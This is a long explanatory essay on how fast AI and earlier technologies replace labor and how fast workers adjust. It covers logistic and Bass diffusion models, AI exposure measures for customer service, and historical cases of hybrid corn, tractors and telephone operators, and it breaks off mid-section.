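# Forecasting how fast AI replaces labor and how fast workers adjust

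## Two speeds and how each is measured

When a technology takes over paid work, two processes begin. Firms adopt the technology, which can take anywhere from a few years to most of a century, and the people who did the work find something else to do or fail to. Economists call the first process diffusion and the second adjustment. Losing the same number of jobs can do little harm or a great deal, depending on how fast the jobs disappear and how fast workers can move to other work. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment tends to overlook both speeds and focus on how many jobs will eventually be lost.

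Customer service representatives answer questions and handle orders in nearly every industry. In its occupational profile *Customer Service Representatives*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 373,400 openings a year between 2022 and 2032, all to replace workers who leave. If AI eventually removed two million of these jobs, a deliberately severe figure, and the losses were spread evenly over thirty years, about 67,000 jobs would disappear each year. Employers could absorb that by leaving fewer than one in five openings unfilled. Over five years, the loss would be 400,000 jobs a year, more than the number of workers who leave, so employers would have to lay people off even if they all stopped hiring.

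Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, uses a model in which displaced workers wait for a limited number of retraining places to argue that the speed of automation matters at least as much as its extent. The final number of jobs is a separate and probably harder question, since it depends partly on occupations that don't exist yet. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that three in five jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. What follows concerns only speed.

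### The terms, and an occupation that pulls them apart

A *task* is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter, and an occupation is a set of tasks. The US government's O\*NET database lists the tasks and skills in each occupation, and much of the research on AI and work starts from it. A *routine job* consists mainly of tasks that follow explicit rules, such as filing or machine tending.

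*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. *Observed exposure* counts only the tasks for which AI use has been recorded, weighted by type of use. *Adoption* is the share of workers, firms or working hours using the technology at a given date, and *diffusion* is its spread over time. *Substitution* means that a machine does work people were paid to do. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of openings in an occupation, because of substitution. *Adjustment* is how a workforce responds, as people change occupation, retrain, move, retire or leave the labor force, and newcomers choose other work.

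One of these does not automatically lead to the next, as customer service shows. It is among the occupations most exposed to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, an August 2026 classification that combines five outside measures, places customer service among the 206 occupations in the highest of its four groups, the trade publication TechInformed reported. The AI company Anthropic built a measure of observed exposure from records of how people use its model Claude. Customer service ranks second of all occupations on that measure, with more than 70 percent of tasks covered, according to the trade publication CMSWire.

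The Bureau cautions that these usage measures match AI conversations to tasks and do not show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job. For example, a shop owner who asks Claude to word a reply to an angry customer adds to the score for customer service representatives.

Measuring adoption requires surveying workers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report on a Danish survey from late 2024, with responses from 25,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer support. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 percent of workers had tried one at work and only 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and trained people on it, the figures were 93 and 28 percent. Because the comparison holds occupation constant, exposure scores would not capture any of this difference.

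High adoption had not brought displacement by then either. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and earnings through December 2024. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed relative to those that did not, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2 percent. The estimate for customer support alone was also near zero, but its margin of error was wide, so the study could have missed a modest loss there. Part of the explanation is that 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Software that handles a whole call also differs from a chatbot that helps a person answer faster, and it has improved a good deal since 2024.

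Firms do report replacing workers with AI and then cutting jobs. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles because it needed fewer people. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute, advises caution with such statements, since executives under pressure to show results from AI have a reason to credit it with cuts they would have made anyway. American customer service jobs can also be lost to offshoring. Call center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to industry figures reported in Rogelberg (2026), *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Most of that decade came before generative AI, so the growth is weak evidence about AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported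 that customer service led the losses among AI-exposed occupations for a second year in 2025, but showing that AI displaced those workers takes further argument.

### The logistic curve

For the first speed there is a standard piece of mathematics. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts come round. Economists and engineers have described substitution this way since Mansfield in 1961 and Fisher and Pry in 1971, in a literature that *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) reviews in brief. The simplest such path is the logistic curve:

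da/dt = k · a · (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the ceiling that adoption has reached, t is time in years, and k sets the speed. If 60 percent of firms will ever use a technology and 30 percent do now, a is one half. Growth depends on the product of a and 1 − a. The usual explanation is that people adopt after contact with existing users, so growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slow again near the ceiling, when few people are left to persuade.

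Rearranging and integrating gives ln(a/(1 − a)) = kt + constant, so the logarithm of the odds rises linearly with time. The odds are 1 to 9 when a is 10 percent and 9 to 1 when it is 90 percent. Between those points the logarithm rises by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, which takes about 4.4/k years. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where a(1 − a) is one quarter and adoption gains k/4 of the ceiling per year. The last column below applies this to the two million customer service jobs, assuming that job losses track adoption exactly.

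| k | Years from 1 to 10 percent | Years from 10 to 90 percent | Share of the ceiling gained per year at the steepest point | Jobs lost per year at the steepest point, of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16.0 | 29.3 | 3.75% | 75,000 |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 7.5% | 150,000 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 25% | 500,000 |

The total is the same in every row. As Levy Yeyati points out, doubling k doubles the highest rate of loss but does not change the total.

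At k = 0.3, a technology can take eight years to climb from 1 to 10 percent and still be on course to take over. This is one reason people in the early years of a diffusion so often conclude that nothing is happening.

The formula needs a ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about it. While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1, so adoption grows at roughly the rate k whatever the ceiling is. The rate k isn't fixed either. Levy Yeyati treats it as the result of many firms' decisions about when to reorganize around a technology, and those decisions shift with prices, regulation and what competitors do.

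### Ways of forecasting the first speed

Forecasters have used six main methods, and they differ a good deal in what anyone can learn from them about dates.

1. Adoption curves. A forecaster fits an S-curve to early figures and runs it forward, which produces a date for every level of adoption, but only after some adoption has happened and only if the guess at the ceiling is good.
2. Trend projections. Statisticians extend past changes in employment to a fixed year, usually ten years out, which dates the end point but not the path to it, and a new technology has no past to extend.
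3. Exposure scores. Researchers rate how much of each occupation's work a technology could do, which gives a ranking of occupations and no date at all.
4. Cost and capability estimates. Testers check whether a machine can do the work, and ideally whether it does so for less than the wage, which suggests the earliest date at which substitution could pay and leaves open when firms will act.
5. Surveys of workers and firms. These measure adoption today, and repeated surveys measure its speed so far, though a respondent's plans for next year are a poor guide to the year after.
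6. Expert forecasts. Experts will name a date outright, but the reasoning behind it is often hard to check, and the dates disagree.

The disagreement in the last item is large. Tawil sorts the prominent views on AI and jobs into camps. One expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade, and another expects gradual change over several decades or longer. The camps disagree partly about what AI can do and partly about how quickly firms can adopt it. Tests of the fourth kind help only with the question of what AI can do. In one set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. That is strong evidence of what firms could do with AI, but not of when they will do it.

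Exposure scores cause the most confusion because people often quote them as forecasts. An exposure score doesn't include a date for any change in employment. Any date given with it refers to the technology the raters had in mind. For example, the three theoretical measures in the Bureau's classification assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. The score also doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall. The Bureau puts web developers and customer service representatives in the same "very high" exposure group, but it projects that between 2025 and 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers and shrink by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives.

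That 5 percent comes from the second method, with some adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its projections on historical trends and, because generative AI has no long history, added research on occupations identified by exposure scores. Its projection for customer service is the same, after rounding, as the one it gave for 2022 to 2032. The match may reflect sound judgment about how slowly large occupations change, or it may be what a trend-based method produces when the trend is about to break, and we will need later data to know which.

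### Measuring the second speed

Adjustment has no standard curve. Researchers follow it along several margins, each with its own data and its own blind spot.

The job-finding rate, the share of people out of work in one month who have work the next, is the quickest measure to show trouble. Statistical agencies calculate it by interviewing the same households in successive months. It misses people who go straight from one job to another, often at lower pay. To measure lost pay, researchers use years of tax or payroll records to compare the earnings of people who lost a job with those of similar people who kept theirs. The gap can last long after the person is back at work.

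Occupational switching is harder to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard measured it by counting the hours each worker had spent, in earlier months, in the occupation they held in December 2024. By that measure, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more than non-users had, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The earnings of users who switched also grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. A high rate of switching may therefore mean that people are leaving a worsening occupation or that they have found a better one, and telling which requires pay records from before and after the move.

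People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall even if they haven't found jobs. Researchers therefore also have to look at participation, the share of adults who either work or look for work. This weakens one popular argument about call centers. Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who takes falling unemployment in the Philippines and India since 2021 as a sign that AI has not displaced offshore workers. But unemployment in 2021 was still high from the pandemic, and the rate alone doesn't show how many people found work and how many gave up looking.

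The last margin is the choices of entrants. An *incumbent* is someone already in an occupation when it changes, and an *entrant* is someone who starts work afterwards. Incumbents have skills and pay tied to the occupation and stand to lose both. An entrant who can't get into the occupation loses an option and chooses something else, which layoff statistics don't record. If enough incumbents retire, an occupation can shrink by a third without any dismissals. This is roughly what makes slow change bearable, and it means that any loss falls on people who never held the job. Researchers look for that loss in hiring by age and in what students choose to study.

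In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give a current example from American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Their headline figure is the resulting 19 percent relative shortfall (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). It came mainly from fewer hires, with little from extra departures. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, so a study of them alone would have missed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the shortfall without claiming that AI caused it. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, and firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it.

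The choice of sample matters as much for incumbents. Everyone in the Danish survey held a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the survey excluded people who had already left. To look for displacement, Humlum and Vestergaard tracked people who had worked at the same workplaces before the release of ChatGPT, including those who later left. They found no relative loss of hours.

The ten cases that follow, in rough chronological order, are hybrid corn, farm tractors, telephone operators, office computers, Chinese imports, jobs that economists rated as offshorable, jobs that they rated as computerizable, radiologists, truck drivers and generative AI. Each has either a forecast specific enough to compare with what later happened (an *ex-post test*) or good records of how workers fared. Chinese imports are included, though they are not a technology, because they hit American factory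 towns quickly and economists have followed the workers closely. The set leans toward the United States and toward forecasts that people still remember. These ten hand-picked cases can show how a method goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

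## Hybrid corn and farm tractors: forecasting from an adoption curve

Iowa farmers took about four years to go from planting hybrid seed on a tenth of their corn land to planting it on nine tenths. Tractors took about thirty years to go from supplying a tenth of the horsepower on American farms to supplying nine tenths. The two changes overlapped on many of the same farms, so the gap can't be explained only by some farmers being readier for change than others.

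### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn that are themselves poor plants. The crosses they kept yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. Breeders had the idea by 1908 and a practical way of producing the seed by 1918, but farmers could not buy it in quantity until the early 1930s.

In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace, a farm journalist and corn breeder, wrote in the *Prairie Farmer* that nobody yet had hybrid seed corn to sell, but that the hybrid corn revolution would come within 10 or 15 years. He was right about Iowa, where hybrids passed 10 percent of corn acreage in about 1936 and reached 90 percent in 1940. Wallace had no adoption data to fit a curve to, but he knew the state of the breeding work. A year later he founded the first company to sell only hybrid seed corn, which may have helped his forecast come true.

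Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a University of Chicago dissertation, later fitted the logistic curve described above to the yearly share of corn acreage under hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Griliches first chose the ceiling K for each area by eye, plotting the area's figures on graph paper ruled so that a logistic curve looks straight and trying different ceilings until it did. Ordinary regression then gave a and b in the straight-line equation ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, where P is the share planted with hybrids and t is the year. The rate b is the k of the earlier formula, and the last column here is calculated from it.

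| State | Year it reached 10 percent of its ceiling | Rate b | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) | Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Griliches described each state's adoption curve by a start date, a rate and a ceiling, then looked for a separate cause of each. He found that the start date depended mostly on seed suppliers. Breeders had to develop a hybrid for each growing season and climate, and seed companies went first to the places where corn was densest. Southern experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s. Alabama farmers who planted no hybrids in 1940 had almost no suitable seed, so a national chart can make them look more reluctant than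 they were.

The rate of adoption depended on profit. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so they were worth more on good land. A 20 percent gain is 8 bushels an acre on land that yields 40, about the Iowa average, but only 4 on land that yields 20, and the seed costs the same. Farmers with more acres of corn also had more to gain. Yield before hybrids and corn acres per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the rate between states. Doubling the pre-hybrid yield was associated with a rate almost 60 percent higher.

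Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, noted that almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrids the first time. They tried the seed on a small part of their land, so they risked only a few rows of corn. According to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, hybrid corn could also spread quickly because it required no dramatic change in farming practice. Griliches estimated that the returns in Kansas were 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of the seed. Few technologies that replace workers are this cheap to try, which is a reason to treat Iowa's adoption rate as close to the fastest we should expect for them.

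The curves fit a little too well to be taken at face value. The acreage figures came from postal surveys that about 70 percent of farmers ignored, and state statisticians then adjusted them. Griliches paraphrased their instructions as "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." He went through the correspondence and thought the effect was small, because the statisticians gave most weight to the actual replies and the figures still jump around from year to year. His judgment seems reasonable for the main corn states but less so for the marginal ones, where the replies were fewest.

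### Tractors

In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) assembled the census record and counted no tractor horsepower for 1910. The West North Central states run from the Dakotas and Minnesota down to Kansas and Missouri. The East South Central states are Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

| Year | Farms with a tractor, United States | West North Central | East South Central | Tractors' share of farm horsepower, United States |
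|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% | 87.7% |
| 1959 (horsepower: 1960) | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 96.6% |

The two national columns describe the same machines. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, yet tractors supplied nearly two thirds of the horsepower, because larger farms bought first. The change would therefore have looked barely under way by share of farms but more than half complete by share of horsepower. The share of farms with a tractor was also never likely to reach 100 percent, because about a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and in many areas these farms probably hired a neighbor or contractor who owned a machine.

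Tractors took so long to spread partly because the machine itself was still improving between 1910 and 1940. Early models were huge, good for plowing but useless among growing plants. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, came out in 1917, and the Farmall, which could cultivate between rows, followed in 1924. Rubber tires, introduced in 1932, let tractors do hauling that had still required horses. Until the early 1940s, most farmers who bought a tractor had good reason to keep a team of horses as well.

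Growth in farm size also contributed to the spread of tractors, but only modestly. Olmstead and Rhode used state figures from 1920 to 1959 to estimate jointly how farm size and tractor adoption affected each other. A state with 10 percent more cropland per farm had odds of tractor ownership about 8 percent higher. Growth in farm size explains about 8 percent of the national rise in adoption (measured as the logarithm of the odds), and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages explain another 22 percent. Most of the rest is a general rise over time, which includes the effects of better machines and the spread of information, but the regression can't separate them. Small farms could also hire tractors instead of buying them, and around the First World War 40 percent or more of tractors did some work for hire on other people's land.

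Horses, the old technology, also got cheaper. As tractors spread, demand for horses fell, and by 1925 a mature horse cost less than half its 1915 price, after inflation. Feed got cheaper too. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this kept horses competitive and explains the puzzling finding, common in earlier studies, that farming with horses cost about the same as farming with tractors.

The remaining explanation is cheap labor. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. Farming with horses takes a lot of labor, so it became uneconomical only when labor became expensive. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. In their model, farmers rent the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers each year, with no delays for learning or credit, and the number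 of tractors still follows the slow S-shaped path. If wages stay at their 1910 level, the model ends up with about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. If tractor quality stays at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe. Holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference, because the horse itself was a small part of the cost of farming with horses. This conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's account.

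Manuelli and Seshadri chose their model's parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. It fits that path well, but it needs each year's actual wages, prices and tractor quality as inputs. Even with this model, a forecaster in 1920 would have had to predict the Depression and the wartime labor market.

### The farm workforce

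Full-time equivalent employment on American farms fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960, according to Manuelli and Seshadri. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year, equal to the labor of 1.72 million people, or about 27 percent of the decline since 1910. That estimate assumes tractors accounted for three quarters of the labor saved before harvest between 1944 and 1959 and none of the labor saved at harvest. If tractors accounted for all of the preharvest savings, and for a quarter of the harvest savings because new harvesting machines ran on tractor power, the share rises to about 35 percent. Most of the decline therefore had other causes, including cars and trucks.

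Neither study follows individuals, so neither can show how much of the decline came from young people not entering farming. But simple arithmetic suggests that the national decline was slow enough to have happened without anyone leaving farming in mid-career. If a farm career lasts 40 years and workers are spread evenly by age, a fortieth of the original workforce retires each year, and everyone farming in 1910 would have retired by 1960. Employment could then have halved over that period if about half as many young people took up farming as retired from it.

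In some regions, farms mechanized too quickly for retirement alone to absorb the lost jobs. In the East South Central states, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 19 to 47 percent in nine years, and the mechanical cotton picker arrived at about the same time. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, describe workers, especially African Americans, leaving the cotton fields after the Second World War, until by 1970 the South's rural labor force had largely gone. In twenty years, retirement removes only half of a workforce spread evenly across ages, so if a region loses most of its farm workers in that time, many of them must leave in mid-life. National averages don't show these regional differences.

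Causation also ran in both directions. Manuelli and Seshadri's model tracks farm employment well, which they take as evidence that machines displaced farm workers. But the model takes wages as given, and the doubling of farm wages during the 1940s looks at least as much like factories drawing workers away. If so, some farmers bought tractors because their workers had already left. That kind of substitution is much gentler on workers, but the aggregate data look the same in either case.

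### Fitting the curve before the story is over

Griliches fitted curves to the spread of hybrid corn when it was nearly complete, and called them a summary device, somewhat more sophisticated than an average. A forecaster has to fit the curve before most of the adoption has happened.

The best-known tool for this comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, divided buyers into innovators, who buy without regard to what others have done, and imitators, who respond to the number of people who already own the product. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far,

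dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where p is the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. Multiplying by m, the number of eventual buyers, gives sales per year. When p is zero this is the logistic curve. The practical gain from p is that the process can start from nothing, whereas a logistic curve needs some users already in place. Sales peak just short of the point where half the eventual buyers have bought, provided q is much larger than p, as it usually is.

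From the first few years of sales, Bass forecast that American purchases of color television sets would peak in 1968 at about 6.7 million, while manufacturers were planning for much more. Sales did peak in 1968, at roughly 6.2 million, and had fallen by 1970. People remember the model for this success, but sales recovered in 1971 and reached around 10 million a year by 1973. Some of those sales were second sets and replacements, which the model leaves out. Still, most American homes had no color set in 1968, so the market was far from its limit. Bass correctly predicted the date and approximate height of the first peak, which was what manufacturers needed to know, but the long-run market was much larger than a 1968 peak would imply.

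The ceiling is the hard part to estimate. Suppose surveys find that 1.0 percent of firms use a technology in year 0, 1.5 percent in year 1 and 2.2 percent in year 2. Two logistic curves with different ceilings pass through all three figures, to the precision given.

| Year | Ceiling 80%, rate 0.40 | Ceiling 20%, rate 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
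| 5 | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 15.6% |
| 15 | 66.9% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 77.9% | 19.9% |

At year 5 the curves are less than a percentage point apart, so a survey of 2,000 firms, with a margin of error of about a point either way, might not distinguish them. By year 10 one curve is twice as high as the other. At its steepest, the first curve rises by 8 points a year and the second by about 2, so a firm's staff could face four times as much change in a year under the first.

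Three exact figures are enough to fix a logistic curve, which has three unknowns, but a small change in one of them can change the estimated ceiling greatly. Figures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2 percent give a ceiling of 12 percent. Changing the last figure to 2.23 raises the ceiling to 29 percent, and at 2.25 there is no ceiling. The same difficulty applies to any early series, including those for generative AI.

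Estimates from an adoption curve improve as data accumulate, but slowly and with a consistent bias. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as each new year of figures came in. On average, when the observed number of adopters was 10 percent higher, the estimated market was about 5 percent larger and the coefficient of imitation about 10 percent lower. The bias remained when they fitted the model to artificial data generated from the model itself with some random noise. In realistic conditions, the estimated market could be 20 percent too small and the imitation coefficient 30 percent too high. A curve fitted early therefore tends to show adoption quickly approaching a limit not far above the latest figure, and its user is likely to conclude that the change is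 almost over.

Assuming a ceiling removes that bias but not others. In 1920, 3.6 percent of farms had tractors, and in 1930, 13.5 percent did. A logistic curve drawn through those two figures with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 39 percent for 1940 and 73 percent for 1950, but the actual figures were 23 and 47. Griliches thought that even for tractors, only the worst Depression years had visibly disturbed the smooth pattern of growth. That disturbance was enough to make this forecast 16 points too high after ten years and 26 points too high after twenty.

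Adoption ceilings also change. In his dissertation, Griliches estimated them at 53 percent of corn acreage in Louisiana and 60 percent in Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80 percent, and warned that better hybrids or better markets for corn would change the ceiling again.

The more useful part of Griliches's work for a forecaster is the link between profit and the rate of adoption, because profit can be estimated before adoption starts. Someone in 1940 who knew Alabama's corn yields and farm sizes could have predicted, without any Alabama adoption data, that hybrids would spread more slowly there than in Iowa. They would still have had to guess the start date, which depended on when somebody bred a hybrid that grew well in Alabama.

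## Telephone operators: a switch invented in 1889 and fully adopted in 1978

The automatic telephone switch was invented in 1889 but did not replace the last manual exchange until 1978, although the change in any one town took a few minutes. Much of the delay came from the need to change telephones, numbers, buildings, accounts and customers' habits along with the switch. A farmer, by contrast, could try hybrid seed on a few rows and leave the rest of the farm as it was.

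### From Kansas City to Catalina Island

In the early telephone system, an operator connected every call. When a subscriber wanted to make a call, a light came on at the local exchange, and the operator asked for the number and joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine to do this in March 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was sending Strowger's calls to that competitor. In later versions, callers turned a dial, and each turn sent a pulse down the line that moved selectors at the exchange until they reached the right telephone.

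AT&T's Bell System, a group of regional companies that ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Feigenbaum and Gross report that 32 percent of Bell telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Installations then stopped for most of the Second World War because the government restricted copper. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, where about 2,000 people lived, switched to dial at midnight on June 4, 1978.

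In 1930, an internal AT&T memorandum warned that, at the current rate of growth, the company would need most of the young women in American cities as operators "in a few years". Rose Sullivan used the same phrase in 1940, at congressional hearings where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions, when she testified that the service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized".

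The growth behind the 1930 forecast stopped almost at once, as the number of American telephones fell from 18.5 million in 1927 to 17.4 million in 1932. Sullivan's "few years" turned out to be 38. Even the figures of the time pointed to a later date, since dial had gained 28 percentage points in ten years, and at that pace the remaining 40 would have taken another 14 years. A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 90 percent in about 1955 and 99 percent in about 1976. That curve rests on only two points, one of them from the end of a depression, so its closeness to the true end date is probably luck, but the two points were enough to rule out "a few years". Sullivan's forecast also came too late for most of the young women who had worked as operators, who had already lost their jobs by then, as the census figures below show.

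### One task tied to many others

AT&T was in a good position to automate because it had capital, enormous scale and its own equipment maker, Western Electric. It began testing automatic equipment in the early 1900s but concluded that the machines offered no real savings and no better service. An operator who took incoming calls could handle 200 to 300 an hour at peak times, and the machines didn't match operators on speed and errors until around 1917. AT&T's engineers then recommended the machines for large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

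Manual switching was failing in large cities. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As a city's network grew, operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard and learn more exchange names, and more calls had to pass through two or three people.

Besides connecting a call, the operator timed it, wrote the billing ticket, helped callers who had the wrong number and passed on emergencies. Subscribers identified each other by an exchange name and four digits, and callers couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only numerals. AT&T printed letters beside the numerals so that callers could dial the start of the name. Every subscriber needed a new telephone, a new directory and lessons in dialing, and some resented having to dial for themselves. Exchanges needed rewiring and sometimes a new building. Costs moved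 from wages to equipment, which changed the case the company had to make to the regulators who approved its prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross put the argument into a small model. A firm carries out n activities, such as billing or directory service. Each needs a task of its own and also a shared task, here the connecting of calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of the activity by α/2. If both tasks use the same method, manual or automatic, the firm saves a further β because they fit together. The cost of each activity, before an adjustment for the number of activities, is then

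- 1 − β if everything is manual,
- 1 − α/2 if only the switching is automatic,
- 1 − α − β if everything is automatic.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Automating the switching alone raises the company's cost from 0.85 to 0.90, and it raises the cost whenever β is larger than α/2. The finished system would lower the cost to 0.65, but to reach it the company has to pay for n + 1 conversions instead of one.

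Census records show some of this rearrangement inside the telephone companies. Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in cities of up to 100,000 people that switched to dial with changes in cities that had not. The switch reduced the number of operators by about 36 percent. (They report nearly 50 percent, but their estimate of −0.443 is a change in the logarithm.) After the switch, the companies employed about 14 percent more electrical engineers, 10 percent more female clerks and 9 percent more managers.

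From this they draw a distinction between independent and interdependent tasks. A machine can take over an *independent* task without changing the work around it, as washing machines did with laundering. An *interdependent* task is one that many other tasks rely on, so a firm has to change those as well. Stores that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s also needed inventory software, staff training and suppliers willing to print barcodes. In their 2023 revision, Feigenbaum and Gross thought this could help explain why firms had adopted AI sooner for detecting fraud than for discovering drugs. By the same reasoning, a firm can easily add software that drafts replies to customers, but software that settles complaints needs access to orders and permission to pay refunds.

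The distinction can help predict which of two technologies will probably spread more slowly, but not how many years either will take. Feigenbaum and Gross mapped the connected activities of only one company, AT&T, from its archives, and they already knew that its adoption had been delayed. The thirty years before 1919 can also be partly explained more simply, because for much of that time the machines were no better than the operators.

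### Large exchanges first

AT&T knew by 1919 how to replace operators with mechanical switches, but took almost sixty years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay mainly to the size of local markets. If serving each possible connection costs c by hand and c′ by machine, an exchange with Q subscribers saves roughly (c − c′)Q²/2 by switching to machines. An exchange with ten times as many subscribers therefore saves about a hundred times as much. As machines slowly get cheaper, they become profitable in big cities long before they do in small towns.

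The order in which cities switched fits this. Among the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79 percent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so many small exchanges were left to convert. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch earlier, so scarce labor does not seem to have determined the order, although high farm wages may have done so for tractors.

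The squared term probably exaggerates how steeply costs rose. Across the whole industry, staff per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial exchanges, which seems unlikely if costs were rising that steeply everywhere. There were also exceptions among small exchanges. Some small independent companies installed Strowger's equipment in rural exchanges decades before AT&T used it, because they could not afford an operator through the night. The equipment let them offer night service, a benefit that a calculation of wages saved would have missed.

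### Was AT&T slow because it was a monopoly?

From 1913 AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly, with state and federal regulators setting its prices to limit its return on capital. Although a firm that can't keep its savings has little reason to cut costs, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this kind of regulation rewards investment in equipment, because the company can cite the expense when it asks for higher prices. Newspapers often reported a rate increase along with the change to dial. If the regulator fixes the profit margin, a company can earn more only by growing, which the switchboards were preventing.

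They also look at Britain, which opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia, where the change took from 1912 to 1991. These cases show that American regulation didn't cause the slow adoption, but they can't show how competition would have affected it, since a state postal service ran the telephones in both countries.

The independent American companies are a better comparison. Thousands of them entered the business after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, and in many cities they competed directly with AT&T. Strowger's equipment was on the market, yet only a handful bought it over the next 25 years. Competition may have slowed adoption, because companies that split a city each had fewer subscribers over whom to spread the cost of a machine. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study that found cement plants with more competitors were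 less likely to install efficient kilns. The monopoly explanation therefore looks weak for the years before 1919, but there is no competitive market to use as a comparison for the sixty years afterwards.

### Slow in the country, sudden in the city

A local telephone company usually spent two to three years preparing an exchange for dial. Then, typically at midnight on a Saturday, technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected the automatic equipment.

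The dates varied for reasons that often had little to do with the city. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to automatic service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939, because the managers of each regional company made their own decisions. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this variation to measure what happened to workers. They found the dates by going through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and a list in AT&T's archives. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once, and 261 of them had switched by the 1940 census. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared changes in cities that switched with changes in cities still on manual service, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

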